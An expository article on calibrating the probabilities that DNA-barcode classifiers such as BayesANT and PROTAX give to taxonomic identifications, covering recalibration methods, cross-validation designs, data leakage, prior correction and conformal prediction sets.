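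These figures come from the 2022 version of the paper, and at least one exponent changed afterwards. The chapter on BayesANT in Zito's thesis, which has the same title as the 2023 journal article, gives exponents of 0.1 and 0.06 "depending on the testing scenario", without specifying which exponent was used in which scenario. The 2022 results don't explain the change, because with an exponent of 0.1 the average species probability was not above the accuracy in either test, so there was no reason to lower the exponent. Zito and colleagues may also have changed the model or the test sets, or given more weight to other ranks. The average probabilities from 2022 may therefore not apply to the journal version. Zito (2022), in *Data and Files for Zito, Rigon and Dunson (2022)*, provides the sequences and an R script that reproduces the tables, so other researchers can test different exponents.

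### More flexible corrections

Other recalibration methods drop the assumption that one factor corrects every query. Most of them deal with yes-or-no questions, which for a taxonomic classifier can be whether the reported species is correct.

**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve with two constants, *a* and *b*:

corrected *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* × score + *b*))).

The score can be any number. If it is the log of the odds between two candidates and *b* is zero, *a* has exactly the same effect as ρ. Allowing *b* to vary can make a large difference. In the example with two groups of moths, *a* = 0.0185 and *b* = 1.34 give 0.90 for the first group and 0.80 for the second, both correct. However, two constants can always fit two groups, so this is little evidence of how well the curve would fit real data.

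John Platt, who proposed the method in 1999, recommended fitting the curve to scores from cross-validation. A curve fitted to scores on the training data would give high-scoring names a probability close to 1.

**Beta calibration** uses three constants and treats *p* and 1 − *p* separately:

log odds of being right = *a* log *p* − *b* log(1 − *p*) + *c*.

With *a* = *b* and *c* = 0, this is the same as applying the exponent to two candidates. The curve can correct high probabilities more strongly than low ones if *a* and *b* differ.

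**Isotonic regression** has no formula for the curve and requires only that the corrected probability never falls as the score rises. It starts with the share right at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower share right, it merges the neighbouring groups:

| Score | Sequences | Right | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 6 | 0.70 |
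| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |

The groups at 0.70 and 0.80 are out of order, so both get their combined rate of 14 in 20. This flexibility is risky when there are few data. If all ten sequences at 0.90 had been right, the corrected probability would be 1.00, and a single later mistake at that score would make the log loss infinite.

**Venn–Abers prediction** reduces that risk by running isotonic regression twice for each new query. It adds the query to the held-out data first as a wrong identification and then as a right one. For a query with a score of 0.90, the table gives 9 / 11 = 0.82 and then 10 / 11 = 0.91. The distance between the two values shows how little data the correction rests on. With 900 right out of 1,000 at that score, they would be 0.899 and 0.900. A common way to combine the two values, *p*₀ and *p*₁, is

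*p* = *p*₁ / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₁),

which gives 0.83 here. If all ten sequences had been right, the result would be 0.92 instead of 1.00.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared these four methods on 21 classifiers. The tasks were yes-or-no predictions from tables of data and had nothing to do with DNA. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, set aside part of each training set to fit the correction, and measured the results on the remaining fold. Negative changes are improvements:

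| Method | Average change in log loss | How often log loss improved | Average change in Brier score | How often Brier score improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% | −4.1% | 54.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.9% | 57.5% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | smaller improvement | – |
| Isotonic regression | slightly worse | – | −3.7% | 52.5% |

Isotonic regression improved the average Brier score but not the average log loss, a pattern that a few corrected probabilities of 0 or 1 could produce. Venn–Abers made log loss much worse in fewer cases. It was also the slowest at prediction, more than doubling the average computing time. None of the methods changed the average accuracy much.

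The averages hide large differences between classifiers. The three that ranked among the best before correction, TabICL, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine, seldom gained from any of the methods and often did worse. Setting data aside to fit the corrections also left the classifiers with less to learn from, and Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that their experiment can't separate this effect from that of the corrections themselves.

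BayesANT is more like the classifiers that need correcting. Zito's thesis compares its construction to naive Bayes and linear discriminant analysis, which also combine class frequencies with a simple model of each class. In the benchmark, uncorrected naive Bayes was among the worst classifiers on log loss and tended to do worse than always predicting the class frequencies. Recalibration generally improved linear discriminant analysis. A taxonomic classifier that multiplies evidence from hundreds of linked positions is therefore a good candidate for recalibration, even though the strongest general-purpose models may not be.

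Using these methods on a taxonomy raises two further difficulties. If the correction lowers the reported species from 0.95 to 0.80, the other 0.15 has to be divided among the remaining taxa. Scaling up their probabilities in proportion is easy, but the true species may be a missing one more often than those proportions imply. Fitting a separate curve at each rank can also break coherence, for example by lowering a genus to 0.75 while leaving one of its species at 0.80. BayesANT avoids both difficulties by applying its exponent to the leaf probabilities and then recalculating the sums at higher ranks. An agency that uses only the probability of the reported species can ignore these difficulties and choose beta calibration or Venn–Abers. If it also reports genera, or monitors the probability of a particular pest, it needs a correction that covers the whole list.

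## Which sequences to hold out

An exponent or a recalibration curve will suit future moths only if they resemble the held-out moths that the agency fitted it to. The way the agency splits its library affects how closely the held-out moths match the remaining references and how many belong to species missing from those references. Both can change the probabilities a great deal.

### When held-out sequences represent future ones

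The formal condition is exchangeability. Labelled sequences are exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in any order:

P(*z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₙ) = P(*z*₂, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ), and so on for every other order,

where each *z* is a sequence together with its true taxon. Suppose the agency mixes 1,000 held-out moths with 1,000 moths from next year's traps and removes the tags. If the moths are exchangeable, nobody could use their DNA or their species to sort them back into the two groups any better than by guessing. The share of correct identifications among held-out moths at 0.90 is then a fair estimate for next year's moths at 0.90. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are moths picked at random from a single catch. Museum specimens and trapped moths usually aren't.

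Held-out sequences can be easier or harder to identify than those from the field. When Somervuo and colleagues tested PROTAX, short fragments of mammal DNA from leeches were harder to identify than full-length reference sequences. But PROTAX placed bacterial sequences from a food-processing plant in a genus with at least 90% probability more often than it did the reference sequences, probably because food bacteria are well studied.

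A laboratory can partly check for such differences without identifying any species. Edgar measures how closely sequences match their nearest references, and compares the results for test queries and field samples. In one ten-fold test on bacteria, most queries had a 99% or 100% match in the training data, whereas most sequences from soil and a microbial mat had a best match of 98% or less. A difference like this rules out exchangeability, though finding no difference doesn't prove it.

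### Random folds and leave-one-out

Leave-one-out cross-validation puts a single sequence in each fold. It simulates classifying one more specimen collected in the same way as the library, and it leaves a species without references only when the query was that species' sole sequence. Random folds leave more species without references, because all the sequences of a species can land in the same fold by chance. With *k* folds, a query from a species with *n* sequences has no references left from its own species with a probability of about (1/*k*)^(*n*−1).

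Imagine a library of 1,000 sequences in which 100 species have one sequence each, 100 have two, 100 have three and 100 have four:

| Design | Queries from missing species |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 10% |
| Ten random folds | 12% |
| Five random folds | 16% |
| Two random folds | 33% |

With five folds, about 155 of the 1,000 queries (100 + 200/5 + 300/25 + 400/125) belong to species missing from the training data. The choice of the number of folds, which people often make to save computing time, triples the share of such queries here. Stratified folds, which spread each species over different folds, would bring the share back to 10%.

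These percentages don't describe trap or soil samples. Edgar estimated that 84.5% of the fungal clusters in one soil dataset came from species missing from a library of named fungi. Probabilities fitted with leave-one-out cross-validation on such a library would probably be much too high for that soil.

### Species with a single sequence

Many species in the Finnish arthropod library have only one sequence. Holding out that sequence removes the species from the library, so the test measures how the classifier treats a species with no reference. The agency instead wants to know how often the classifier recognises a species that has one reference.

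In leave-one-out, a query's species is missing from the reference library only if it had a single sequence. Excluding single-sequence species from the test would therefore remove every missing species, and the fitted probabilities would be too high for any trap that catches some. Keeping them makes the share of missing species depend on how many species the curators happened to sequence only once. The mammal library that Somervuo and colleagues used has 2,627 sequences from 1,315 species, with a median of one per species, so at least a quarter of leave-one-out queries would come from missing species.

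The agency can estimate how the classifier performs on species with one reference by thinning better-sampled species. From a species with four sequences, it keeps one as a reference, uses another as the query and sets the other two aside. It repeats this for many species and gives the results the weight appropriate to single-reference species. This assumes that species with one reference are otherwise like species with several, which may not hold because a species with a single specimen in the collection is often rare or hard to identify.

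### Withholding whole taxa

A laboratory can test missing taxa directly by removing every sequence of a species, genus or family at once and using the removed sequences as queries. Every query then comes from a missing taxon, which Edgar objects is unrealistic on its own because nobody knows in advance that a field sequence belongs to a missing genus. The laboratory therefore has to mix in queries from known taxa, as PROTAX does in its training, and choose the proportions itself.

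The result of cross-validation also depends on which taxa it removes. Bayer and colleagues repeated each random removal of families ten times. With 30% of the families removed from a 16S library, a naive Bayes classifier with a probability cut-off of 0.97 classified between 4 and 53 of the 100 bacterial sequences as marine vertebrates. With 70% removed from a COI library, the same type of classifier made this error for between 1 and 82 of them. One split is not enough, because a single random removal could have made the classifier look very accurate or very inaccurate.

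Sampling by family, which Zito and colleagues used for their harder Finnish test, falls between random folds and removing whole taxa. It imitates a survey in which small families supply as many sequences as large ones. Suppose a test takes ten sequences from every family. A family with 1,200 sequences loses less than 1% of them, but a family with 12 keeps only two, and most of its species disappear from the training data. This is why nearly two in five of the Finnish test sequences came from taxa missing from the training data. The design changes both the mixture of families and the share of missing taxa, so it can't show which change worsened the calibration. An exponent tuned this way would probably be too low for a trap that mostly catches a few well-sequenced families.

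### Splitting by similarity

Edgar proposed splitting the library by sequence identity instead. For a target of 97%, each test sequence's best match in the training data is about 97% identical, and the procedure discards any sequence that would be a closer match. Edgar built similar tests at 99%, 95% and 90%. Splitting this way leaves some taxa out of the training data without anyone having to choose their share. At 90%, most bacterial test sequences come from genera missing from the training data, and at 95% some do.

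This design simulates queries at a known distance from the library, and a laboratory can measure that distance for its own samples. For genera identified from the V4 region, the better methods were right for nearly all queries with a 100% match but only about half of those with a 97% match. If 60% of a sample had exact matches and 40% had 97% matches, the expected accuracy would be about 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 70%.

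The choice of split also affects which method looks best. Edgar calculated genus accuracy on V4 as the number of correct names divided by the number of queries that had a known genus or received a name:

| Method | Leave-one-out | Splits by identity |
|---|---|---|
| SINTAX, cut-off 50% | 77.5% | 50.3% |
| Nearest match | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Edgar's version of RDP, cut-off 80% | 70.1% | 46.8% |

The nearest-match rule assigns a genus to every query. It performs better than the cautious version of RDP under leave-one-out, where few genera are missing, but worse when more genera are missing.

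The missing genera also differ between the designs. With the 50% cut-off, SINTAX wrongly named 35.4% of the queries from missing genera under leave-one-out but 20.9% in the splits by identity. A test with the right share of missing taxa can therefore still mislead if those taxa are more closely or more distantly related to the references than the missing taxa in the field.

Splitting by identity also has weaknesses. For the 100% level, Edgar used the complete library as both training and test data, so every query matches itself. That would make exact matches look too reliable wherever two species share a barcode, and anyone using the design for calibration should first remove the query from the training data. The same similarity can also mean different things in different collections. In a large bacterial library, two V4 sequences that were 97% identical came from different species of one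 genus 70% of the time. When Edgar limited each genus to ten sequences, the figure fell to 9%, although the genera were the same. Matching held-out sequences to field sequences by similarity therefore doesn't make the two sets exchangeable.

### Identical barcodes in training and test data

Many specimens of a species carry the same barcode. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *InfoTaxa*, studied 47,260 barcoded insects and other arthropods and found that 73.6% of them shared a barcode with another specimen. Random folds often put one of these specimens in the training data and its match in the test data. With these folds, a small neural network trained on the DNA named 99% of the species correctly. When the researchers kept all specimens with the same barcode in one fold, accuracy fell to 91%.

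The study's main comparison of the two kinds of fold included only species with at least two different barcodes, and it balanced the folds by species. This design should create few missing species. It imitates a known species arriving with a barcode that nobody has sequenced. The study measured accuracy and log loss, not calibration, but the drop suggests how misleading random folds could be. A network that gave each of its identifications a probability of 0.99 would look well calibrated in the random folds, but one in eleven of its identifications would be wrong for new barcodes.

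Identical barcodes are sometimes acceptable in both the training and test sets. If three quarters of the moths in next year's traps will carry a barcode already in the library, random folds with the same proportion of shared barcodes give the better estimate of calibration. Grouped folds suit a survey of a new region, where local populations may carry unfamiliar barcodes. Putting duplicates of a single specimen in both sets is clearly an error, as is testing against labels that depend on the barcode. In this dataset, the curators had harmonised some species names among specimens with the same barcode, so a classifier that predicts those names is partly reproducing the curators' rule.

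Safari, Millan Arias and colleagues (2026), in *BarcodeMAE+*, compared two published fungal test sets with the 5.23 million sequences used for training and found an extreme case of overlap. After they removed test sequences that also occurred in the training data, or whose species did, 526 of 4,247 yeast sequences remained. Their own model's accuracy for yeast genera fell from 96.2% to 73.2%, and that of a model pretrained only on the human genome fell from 90.9% to 35.2%. The human-genome model had scored well because the test matched each sequence to its nearest neighbour in the training data, which was often a copy. The remaining sequences all came from species absent from the training data, so the falls reflect both the removal of copies and the greater difficulty of new species.

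Neural networks can also learn from test data before anyone splits the library, or through the choice of training settings, and a new random split can't undo either kind of leak. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found all 47,260 of their specimens in the catalogue used to train BioCLIP 2, one of the image models they tested. Safari and colleagues chose one training setting by comparing results on the test sets, because neither dataset had a suitable validation set.

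### Correcting for different base rates

Sometimes the held-out sequences differ from future ones only in how common each taxon is. The agency can then correct the probabilities without retraining. It multiplies each one by the taxon's new prior probability divided by its old one, and rescales the results to sum to one:

corrected *p*(*k*) = *p*(*k*) *r*(*k*) / Σ_j *p*(*j*) *r*(*j*), where *r*(*k*) = new prior of *k* / old prior of *k*.

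This follows from Bayes' rule, because the ratio replaces the old prior and leaves the likelihood of the DNA alone.

Two Greenland mosquitoes, *Aedes impiger* and *Aedes nigripes*, have identical COI barcodes, and Somervuo and colleagues report that PROTAX gave some specimens a probability close to 0.50 for each. Suppose a local survey showed that one species was nine times as common as the other. The priors would change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1:

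0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.1.

Both sets of probabilities are calibrated, one for an equal mixture and the other for the local mixture. If the DNA had given odds of 99 to one for the rarer species, the correction would only reduce them to 11 to one, a probability of 0.92. A BayesANT user should apply the correction after the exponent, because the exponent would otherwise shrink the difference in the priors.

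The correction magnifies errors in small probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives a missing species a probability of 0.02 when the right figure is 0.05. If the odds of a missing species are nine times higher in the new region, the corrected probability is 0.16 instead of 0.32. The correction also assumes that sequences from each taxon look the same in both places. This is doubtful for "missing species", which covers a different mix of species in each region.

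A laboratory can use the same idea to reweight a test. In the random Finnish test, BayesANT was right for 93.1% of the sequences from known taxa and 31.1% of those from missing taxa, with average probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.44. If half the queries came from missing taxa and nothing else changed, it would be right for 62% of them, with an average probability of 0.66. BayesANT would then be slightly overconfident, whereas it was slightly underconfident in the original test. The average probability would match the accuracy if about 28% of the queries came from missing taxa.

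### The prior that favoured Finnish fungi

The choice of prior can make a large difference. In the sawdust study, Somervuo and colleagues first treated all species as equally likely, and 3% of the 4,163 clusters had a species probability of at least 90%. When they instead gave 90% of the prior probability to the 4,718 species they could match to a list of Finnish fungi, that share rose to 14%, an increase of roughly 460 clusters.

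Each Finnish species received a prior of 0.9 / 4,718, and each of the others 0.1 / 126,077, a ratio of about 240 to one. Suppose PROTAX is choosing between one Finnish species and one foreign species, and the Finnish species needs a probability of 0.90 to count as reliable. Under the new prior, it reaches 0.90 if its probability under equal priors was only 0.036. PROTAX could therefore report the Finnish species as reliable even when the foreign one was more than 25 times as probable based on the DNA alone.

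This may well be right, since a fungus in a Finnish log is very likely to be a Finnish species. But the 90% figure was an assumption, and the list was incomplete in practice. Nearly 2,000 of its 6,645 species had no match in the taxonomy, and any that the taxonomy contained under another name would have counted as foreign.

To test the extra names, researchers could take a random sample of the 460 extra clusters and identify them by a method that uses neither the list nor the same short stretch of DNA, such as sequencing a second gene or looking for fruit bodies of the reported species on the same logs. A fruit body would support the name, but its absence wouldn't refute it, because a fungus can live in wood for years without fruiting. Checking that the extra names belong to Finnish species wouldn't test them, because the prior favours those names. If the probabilities are right, at least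 90% of the extra names should be correct. The sample should leave out the clusters that were already reliable under equal priors, since those are probably the easiest.

### Checks against independent identifications

The *Global Spore Sampling Project* compared PROTAX-fungi with human experts on airborne fungi. The team collected 2,768 samples at 47 sites around the world and grouped the sequences into clusters at 97% similarity. They selected 500 clusters for review, including 200 that PROTAX could not reliably place in any known phylum. The other 300 formed six groups of 50, ranging from clusters that PROTAX could reliably place in a phylum but not a class to clusters it could reliably place in a species. Within each group, the team took the clusters found in the most samples.

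Two experts then named each sequence by hand, using its 100 best matches in public databases. They judged which references to trust, partly from the reputation of whoever had submitted them, and drew on unpublished knowledge of fungal taxonomy. They knew how the team had selected the clusters, but the sequences came in random order without PROTAX's answers. Each rank at which both PROTAX and the experts gave a name counted as one case:

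| PROTAX's probability | Cases | Differed from the experts | Share wrong to expect if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 861 | 0.35% | at most 10% |
| 50% to 90% | 247 | 9% | 10% to 50% |
| 1% to 50% | 154 | 21% | at least 50% |

Taken at face value, the results show that PROTAX-fungi was underconfident, especially at low probabilities. PROTAX also didn't give a reliable phylum to any of the 189 sequences that the experts identified as plants or animals or couldn't reliably identify as fungi.

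The comparison is encouraging, but it is an imperfect test of calibration. It leaves out cases where the experts stopped at a higher rank than PROTAX, and those are probably among the hardest. The experts were also co-authors who relied on public reference sequences, so a mislabelled reference could have misled both them and PROTAX.

Few of the 861 cases involve species names. Only 50 of the selected clusters had a reliable species name from PROTAX, and for 29 of those the experts were confident only of the genus. That leaves at most 21 species names to compare. Even if all 21 agreed, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 87% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval). For 15 of the 29, the experts gave an uncertain species name, and all 15 matched PROTAX's.

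The project also compared the locations where it had found 1,251 species with those in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, where most fungal records are based on appearance rather than DNA. For 14 species, the two distributions matched worse than 95% of the comparisons with other species, whereas chance alone would produce about 63 such cases. Two of the 14 mismatches came from mistakes in downloading the records. The team concluded that PROTAX's pipeline had given the wrong name in three cases, attributed two to the older records and couldn't decide on the other seven. Many species matched no better than chance, so this check can find suspicious names but can't be used to estimate an error rate.

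In the three wrong cases, either several species had exactly matching references, or PROTAX had given different names to different sequences in the cluster. At least one sequence could still reach a probability of 90%. The probability that a name fits a single sequence is therefore not the probability that it fits the whole cluster, and a validation should test whichever of the two the laboratory reports.

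The correct labels are more certain for artificial samples. A mock community, which is a mixture of DNA from known species, tests the laboratory work as well as the software. Edgar points out that all its members are known and named, so no taxa are missing from the library unless someone removes them. Bayer and colleagues instead simulated sequencing reads from known species for their 2025 comparison, and reported accuracy and error rates but not calibration.

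An agency that traps whole insects can do better, because it can sequence a leg and keep the body. It could draw 200 moths at random from those with a probability near 0.90 and have an entomologist identify them without seeing the DNA result. That would measure the share of correct names to within about four percentage points. The sample would come from the agency's own traps, so it would reflect the real proportion of species missing from the reference database. The main limit is that some species look alike even to an entomologist, and leaving those moths out would make the classifier seem better than it is.

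## Whether cross-validation can guarantee calibration

In the discussion of their 2022 paper, Zito and colleagues write that BayesANT "guarantees well calibrated predictions through a cross validation approach". They are more modest in the methods section, where they accept that the model is bound to be partly wrong and suggest cross-validation as a way to choose the exponent. A statistical guarantee is a conclusion that follows from stated conditions. The paper doesn't list any, but the argument needs five:

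1. The held-out sequences resemble the future ones.
2. Some exponent makes the probabilities calibrated.
3. The laboratory has enough held-out data to find that exponent.
4. Matching the average probability to the accuracy is enough.
5. The classifier that the laboratory uses behaves like the ones it tested.

### Do held-out sequences resemble future ones?

Cross-validation uses only the library, so it can't show whether the sequences from a trap are exchangeable with those in the library. Calibration researchers often assume that they are. Silva Filho and colleagues, for example, limit their survey to classifiers used in the setting where they were calibrated, allowing only for changes in how common each class is or how serious each mistake is.

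The best reply is that a laboratory can correct for differences it can measure. The agency has thousands of unlabelled trap sequences to compare with its held-out ones. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that such a correction can work for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reported species is right. The correction weights each held-out sequence by the frequency of similar sequences in the traps divided by their frequency in the held-out data.

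Suppose 100 held-out moths have top probabilities near 0.90. Of these, 80 match a reference exactly, and 76 of the 80 identifications are right. The other 20 have only a distant match, and 10 are right. The share right is 86%. If half of such moths in the traps have distant matches, each exact match gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each distant match gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted share right is then

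(76 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5) / (80 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5) = 72.5%.

The proof requires the weights to stay between two fixed limits, and its upper bound on the error grows with the square of the ratio between them. Here the ratio is 4, so the bound is 16 times as large as with equal weights. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sequences, so the agency would need about 256 times as many sequences to bring it back to the equal-weights level. If the traps contain kinds of sequence that never occur in the held-out data, reweighting that data cannot account for them.

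The proof also assumes that a given sequence has the same chance of being correctly identified in the library and in the traps. This assumption fails for the two Greenland mosquitoes with identical barcodes whenever one of them is more common in the traps than in the library. Reweighting can correct for a difference in the DNA between the library and the traps, but it can't correct for this kind of difference.

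### Does a suitable exponent exist?

An exponent that achieves mean calibration usually exists. Calibrating the top probability is much more demanding. In the earlier example with two groups of moths, no single exponent could correct both groups.

A study of image classification shows a similar limit. In *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise 759 taxa of diatoms, which are single-celled algae. They fitted a temperature of 2.12, equivalent to an exponent of 0.47, on 2,835 held-out images. On 7,090 test images, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.117 to 0.055. With 15 bins, chance would account for less than 0.01 of the remaining 0.055.

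The published figures are not fully consistent, however. N'gadi and colleagues describe the original network as overconfident and report an accuracy of 95%. At that accuracy, overconfidence alone can't explain a calibration error above 0.05, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Either some probabilities were too low, which a temperature above 1 would tend to make worse, or the figures come from different versions of the network or the data. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

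Gupta and colleagues prove more generally that no one-to-one correction fitted on held-out data can guarantee that calibration error shrinks towards zero as the held-out set grows, for every classifier and every possible source of sequences. A correction is one-to-one if it never turns two different scores into the same probability. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration are all one-to-one.

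The difficulty is that exact scores rarely repeat. Suppose 10,000 held-out moths all have different scores, and consider two possible worlds:

- In one world, every identification has a 50% chance of being right, whatever its score.
- In the other, identifications are always right if the twentieth decimal of the score is even, and always wrong if it is odd.

Half the held-out identifications are right in both worlds, with no visible pattern. A one-to-one correction might reasonably give every moth a probability very close to 0.50, but slightly different for each score. These probabilities are almost perfect in the first world, but in the second they are wrong by about 0.50 for every moth, because identifications with exactly the same probability are either all right or all wrong. An analyst who knew about the twentieth decimal could look for that pattern, but nobody can check for every possible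 one. Gupta and colleagues prove that any limit on the error that holds with 90% probability in every world must be at least 0.20, however many held-out sequences there are.

If the correction gave every moth exactly 0.50, it would be calibrated in both worlds, since half the identifications with that probability are right. This is why binning can succeed. Histogram binning sorts the identifications into *B* bins by score and gives everything in a bin the share right among its held-out sequences. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the error in every bin is at most

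√(2*V* ln(3*B*/α) / *N*) + 3 ln(3*B*/α) / *N*.

Here *N* is the number of held-out sequences in the bin, and *V* is *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share right among them. With ten bins, α = 0.10 and a share right of 90%, the limits are:

| Held-out sequences in the bin | Guaranteed error at most |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 |

The agency would therefore need about 10,000 held-out moths, 1,000 for each bin, to guarantee these probabilities to within five percentage points. The error is usually much smaller than this limit, because the limit has to hold for all the bins at once and for any source of data. The agency can use a small separate sample to choose bins that will each hold about the same number of moths, so that none is nearly empty. Binning also makes the probabilities less sharp, because it discards all differences between the scores within a bin.

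The theorem doesn't strictly apply to BayesANT. It covers yes-or-no questions and corrections that depend on one score, whereas the exponent's effect on the top probability also depends on the other probabilities in the list. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for any correction with a fixed number of constants and a continuous output. The proof also requires scores that can take every value in some interval. A 658-letter barcode has only about 10³⁹⁶ possible forms, so an unlimited supply of moths would eventually include each form many times. No laboratory will ever have that many moths, but a laboratory may see the most common barcodes often enough to check them one by one.

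The best reply to the theorem is that the chance of being right doesn't depend on the twentieth decimal of the score. If that chance changes gradually with the score, a laboratory can estimate it from moths with similar scores, and a flexible one-to-one curve can come close to the true probabilities. A single exponent still fails for the two groups of moths because it has too few settings to fit them both. Its one advantage is that a value of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so tuning need not spoil a classifier that is already calibrated. As Silva Filho and colleagues point out, a logistic curve fitted directly to the probabilities has no such setting and will make a calibrated classifier worse.

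### Are there enough data to find it?

This condition is the easiest to meet for mean calibration, because 1,000 independent sequences determine the exponent to within about 0.01. A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain BayesANT's slight underconfidence in the first Finnish test. An exponent slightly above the round value of 0.1 would probably have removed it.

A laboratory that wants to check smaller groups has too little data to do so precisely. The first test included 884 sequences from missing taxa, enough to estimate the share of correct classifications to within about three percentage points. But the library covers 21 orders, so there are on average only 42 such sequences per order, which widens the margin to about 14 points.

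### Is matching the average enough?

The same test shows what an average can hide. BayesANT was right for 31.1% of the 884 sequences from missing taxa, with an average probability of 0.44, and for 93.1% of the roughly 6,041 from species seen in training. The average probability for the second group follows from the overall average of 0.82:

(0.82 × 6,925 − 0.44 × 884) / 6,041 ≈ 0.88.

Multiplying each average by the number of sequences gives the number of correct identifications that the probabilities imply:

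| True taxon | Sequences | Right, as implied by the probabilities | Actually right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 6,041 | 5,290 | 5,624 | 334 more |
| Missing | 884 | 389 | 275 | 114 fewer |
| All | 6,925 | 5,679 | 5,899 | 220 more |

Overconfidence on missing taxa cancels about a third of the underconfidence on familiar ones. Raising the exponent to remove the remaining underconfidence would probably also raise the probabilities for missing taxa, which are already too high on average.

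Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can show a gap between these two groups, so a fairer test would group the sequences by what BayesANT reported, which the agency can see. BayesANT reported 958 sequences as new. About 689 of them came from missing taxa, but BayesANT placed only 275 in exactly the right place in the taxonomy. Its reports of new taxa were therefore completely right 29% of the time, compared with 94% for its reports of known species. To be calibrated for both kinds of report, BayesANT would need an average probability of about 0.29 when it reports a new taxon and 0.94 when it reports a known species. The 2022 paper doesn't give these averages.

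When BayesANT wrongly reported a species from the library, the query was on average 98.3% similar to that species' references. Many wrong identifications must therefore look much like correct ones, and correcting the probabilities cannot separate the two.

Calibration on average is enough for estimating how many names in a long list are wrong. The agency can also calibrate separately for groups it can recognise beforehand, such as reports of known species and reports of new taxa. Each group then needs its own correction and its own held-out sequences, and the result doesn't show whether the probabilities are calibrated for groups the agency didn't check.

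### Does the final classifier behave like the tested ones?

Cross-validation tests classifiers trained on part of the library, but the laboratory then uses one trained on all of it. The final classifier has more references per species, so it will be more confident. In BayesANT, this effect is usually modest. Take the earlier example of a genus whose barcodes vary at 60 positions, where a new species would have a given letter with a probability of 0.70, and suppose that ξ₀ is 4.25 at each position. A query matches a known species at all 60 positions, and with the exponent of 0.1 that species has a probability of 0.82 against a new one. Leaving the prior aside, adding one more matching reference changes the probability as follows:

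| References in the tested classifier | References in the final classifier | Change in the uncorrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3.2 times higher | 0.82 becomes 0.84 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 times higher | 0.82 becomes 0.86 |

Some of the extra confidence is justified, because more references also make identifications more reliable. Using more folds makes the tested classifiers more similar to the final one.

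A laboratory can also avoid the problem completely by never retraining. It trains one classifier, fits the correction on sequences it has permanently set aside, and uses that same classifier on new queries. Gupta and colleagues' guarantees assume that the trained classifier is fixed in this way. Every sequence set aside is a lost reference, which is a large loss for a library with about three sequences per species. The laboratory would also have to repeat the process whenever it updated its library.

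### Prediction sets

Cross-validation can therefore support the claim that a well-tuned exponent brings BayesANT's average probability close to its accuracy for sequences like the held-out ones. This is narrower than the paper's claim. Stronger guarantees exist, but they apply to other methods, and some are for properties other than calibration.

The best known is split conformal prediction, which gives a list of candidate taxa called a prediction set. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) describes the procedure for cells, and it works in the same way for moths:

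1. Train a classifier on part of the labelled data and hold out the other *n* moths.
2. Give each held-out moth a score of 1 minus the probability of its true species, so that a high score means a poor prediction.
3. Choose the share of misses to allow, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new moth, list every species whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

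Suppose the agency holds out 999 moths and allows 10% of the lists to miss the true species. The threshold is then the 900th lowest score. If that score is 0.92, the agency lists every outcome with a probability of at least 0.08. For the orchard moth, the list contains species A (0.62), species B (0.23) and an unreferenced species of the same genus (0.09), but leaves out everything outside the genus (0.06).

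The list contains the true species with a probability of at least 90%. If the new moth is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The score therefore has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the moth's true species is on the list. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be right for this to hold. A poor classifier still gets 90% coverage, but its lists are longer.

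Unlike a probability, a prediction set can include both A and B when a method can't determine which is right, so it is sure to contain the right one. This is how prediction sets avoid Gupta and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

The true outcome must be one that the classifier can list. If 20% of the agency's moths belong to species missing from the library, a closed classifier can't reach 90% coverage even by listing every species in the library. BayesANT and PROTAX can reach it because they include outcomes for missing taxa, although "a new species in this genus" is less informative than a species name.

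Coverage is an average over queries, which is different from calibration. Suppose 800 of 1,000 moths belong to common species and 200 to rare ones. If the lists include the right species for 784 of the common moths and 116 of the rare ones, coverage is 90% overall, but 98% for the common species and only 58% for the rare ones. Coverage can also differ between short and long lists, so the name on a one-name list may not have a 90% chance of being right. As N'gadi and colleagues note, the guarantee is also an average over the random choice of held-out data. The true coverage of a threshold set with 999 held-out moths is typically within about one percentage point of 90%.

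### Cross-validated prediction sets

Split conformal prediction keeps part of the library out of training. CV+, a cross-validated version that Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani published in 2021 for numerical predictions, uses every sequence for both training and scoring. Other researchers had already adapted the idea to classification. With five folds, the agency trains five classifiers and scores each of its 1,000 moths with the one that wasn't trained on it. To decide whether species A belongs on a new moth's list, it scores A for that moth with each of the five classifiers. It then compares each of the 1,000 moths' scores with A's score from the same classifier, and leaves A out only if A's score is worse in at least 901 comparisons.

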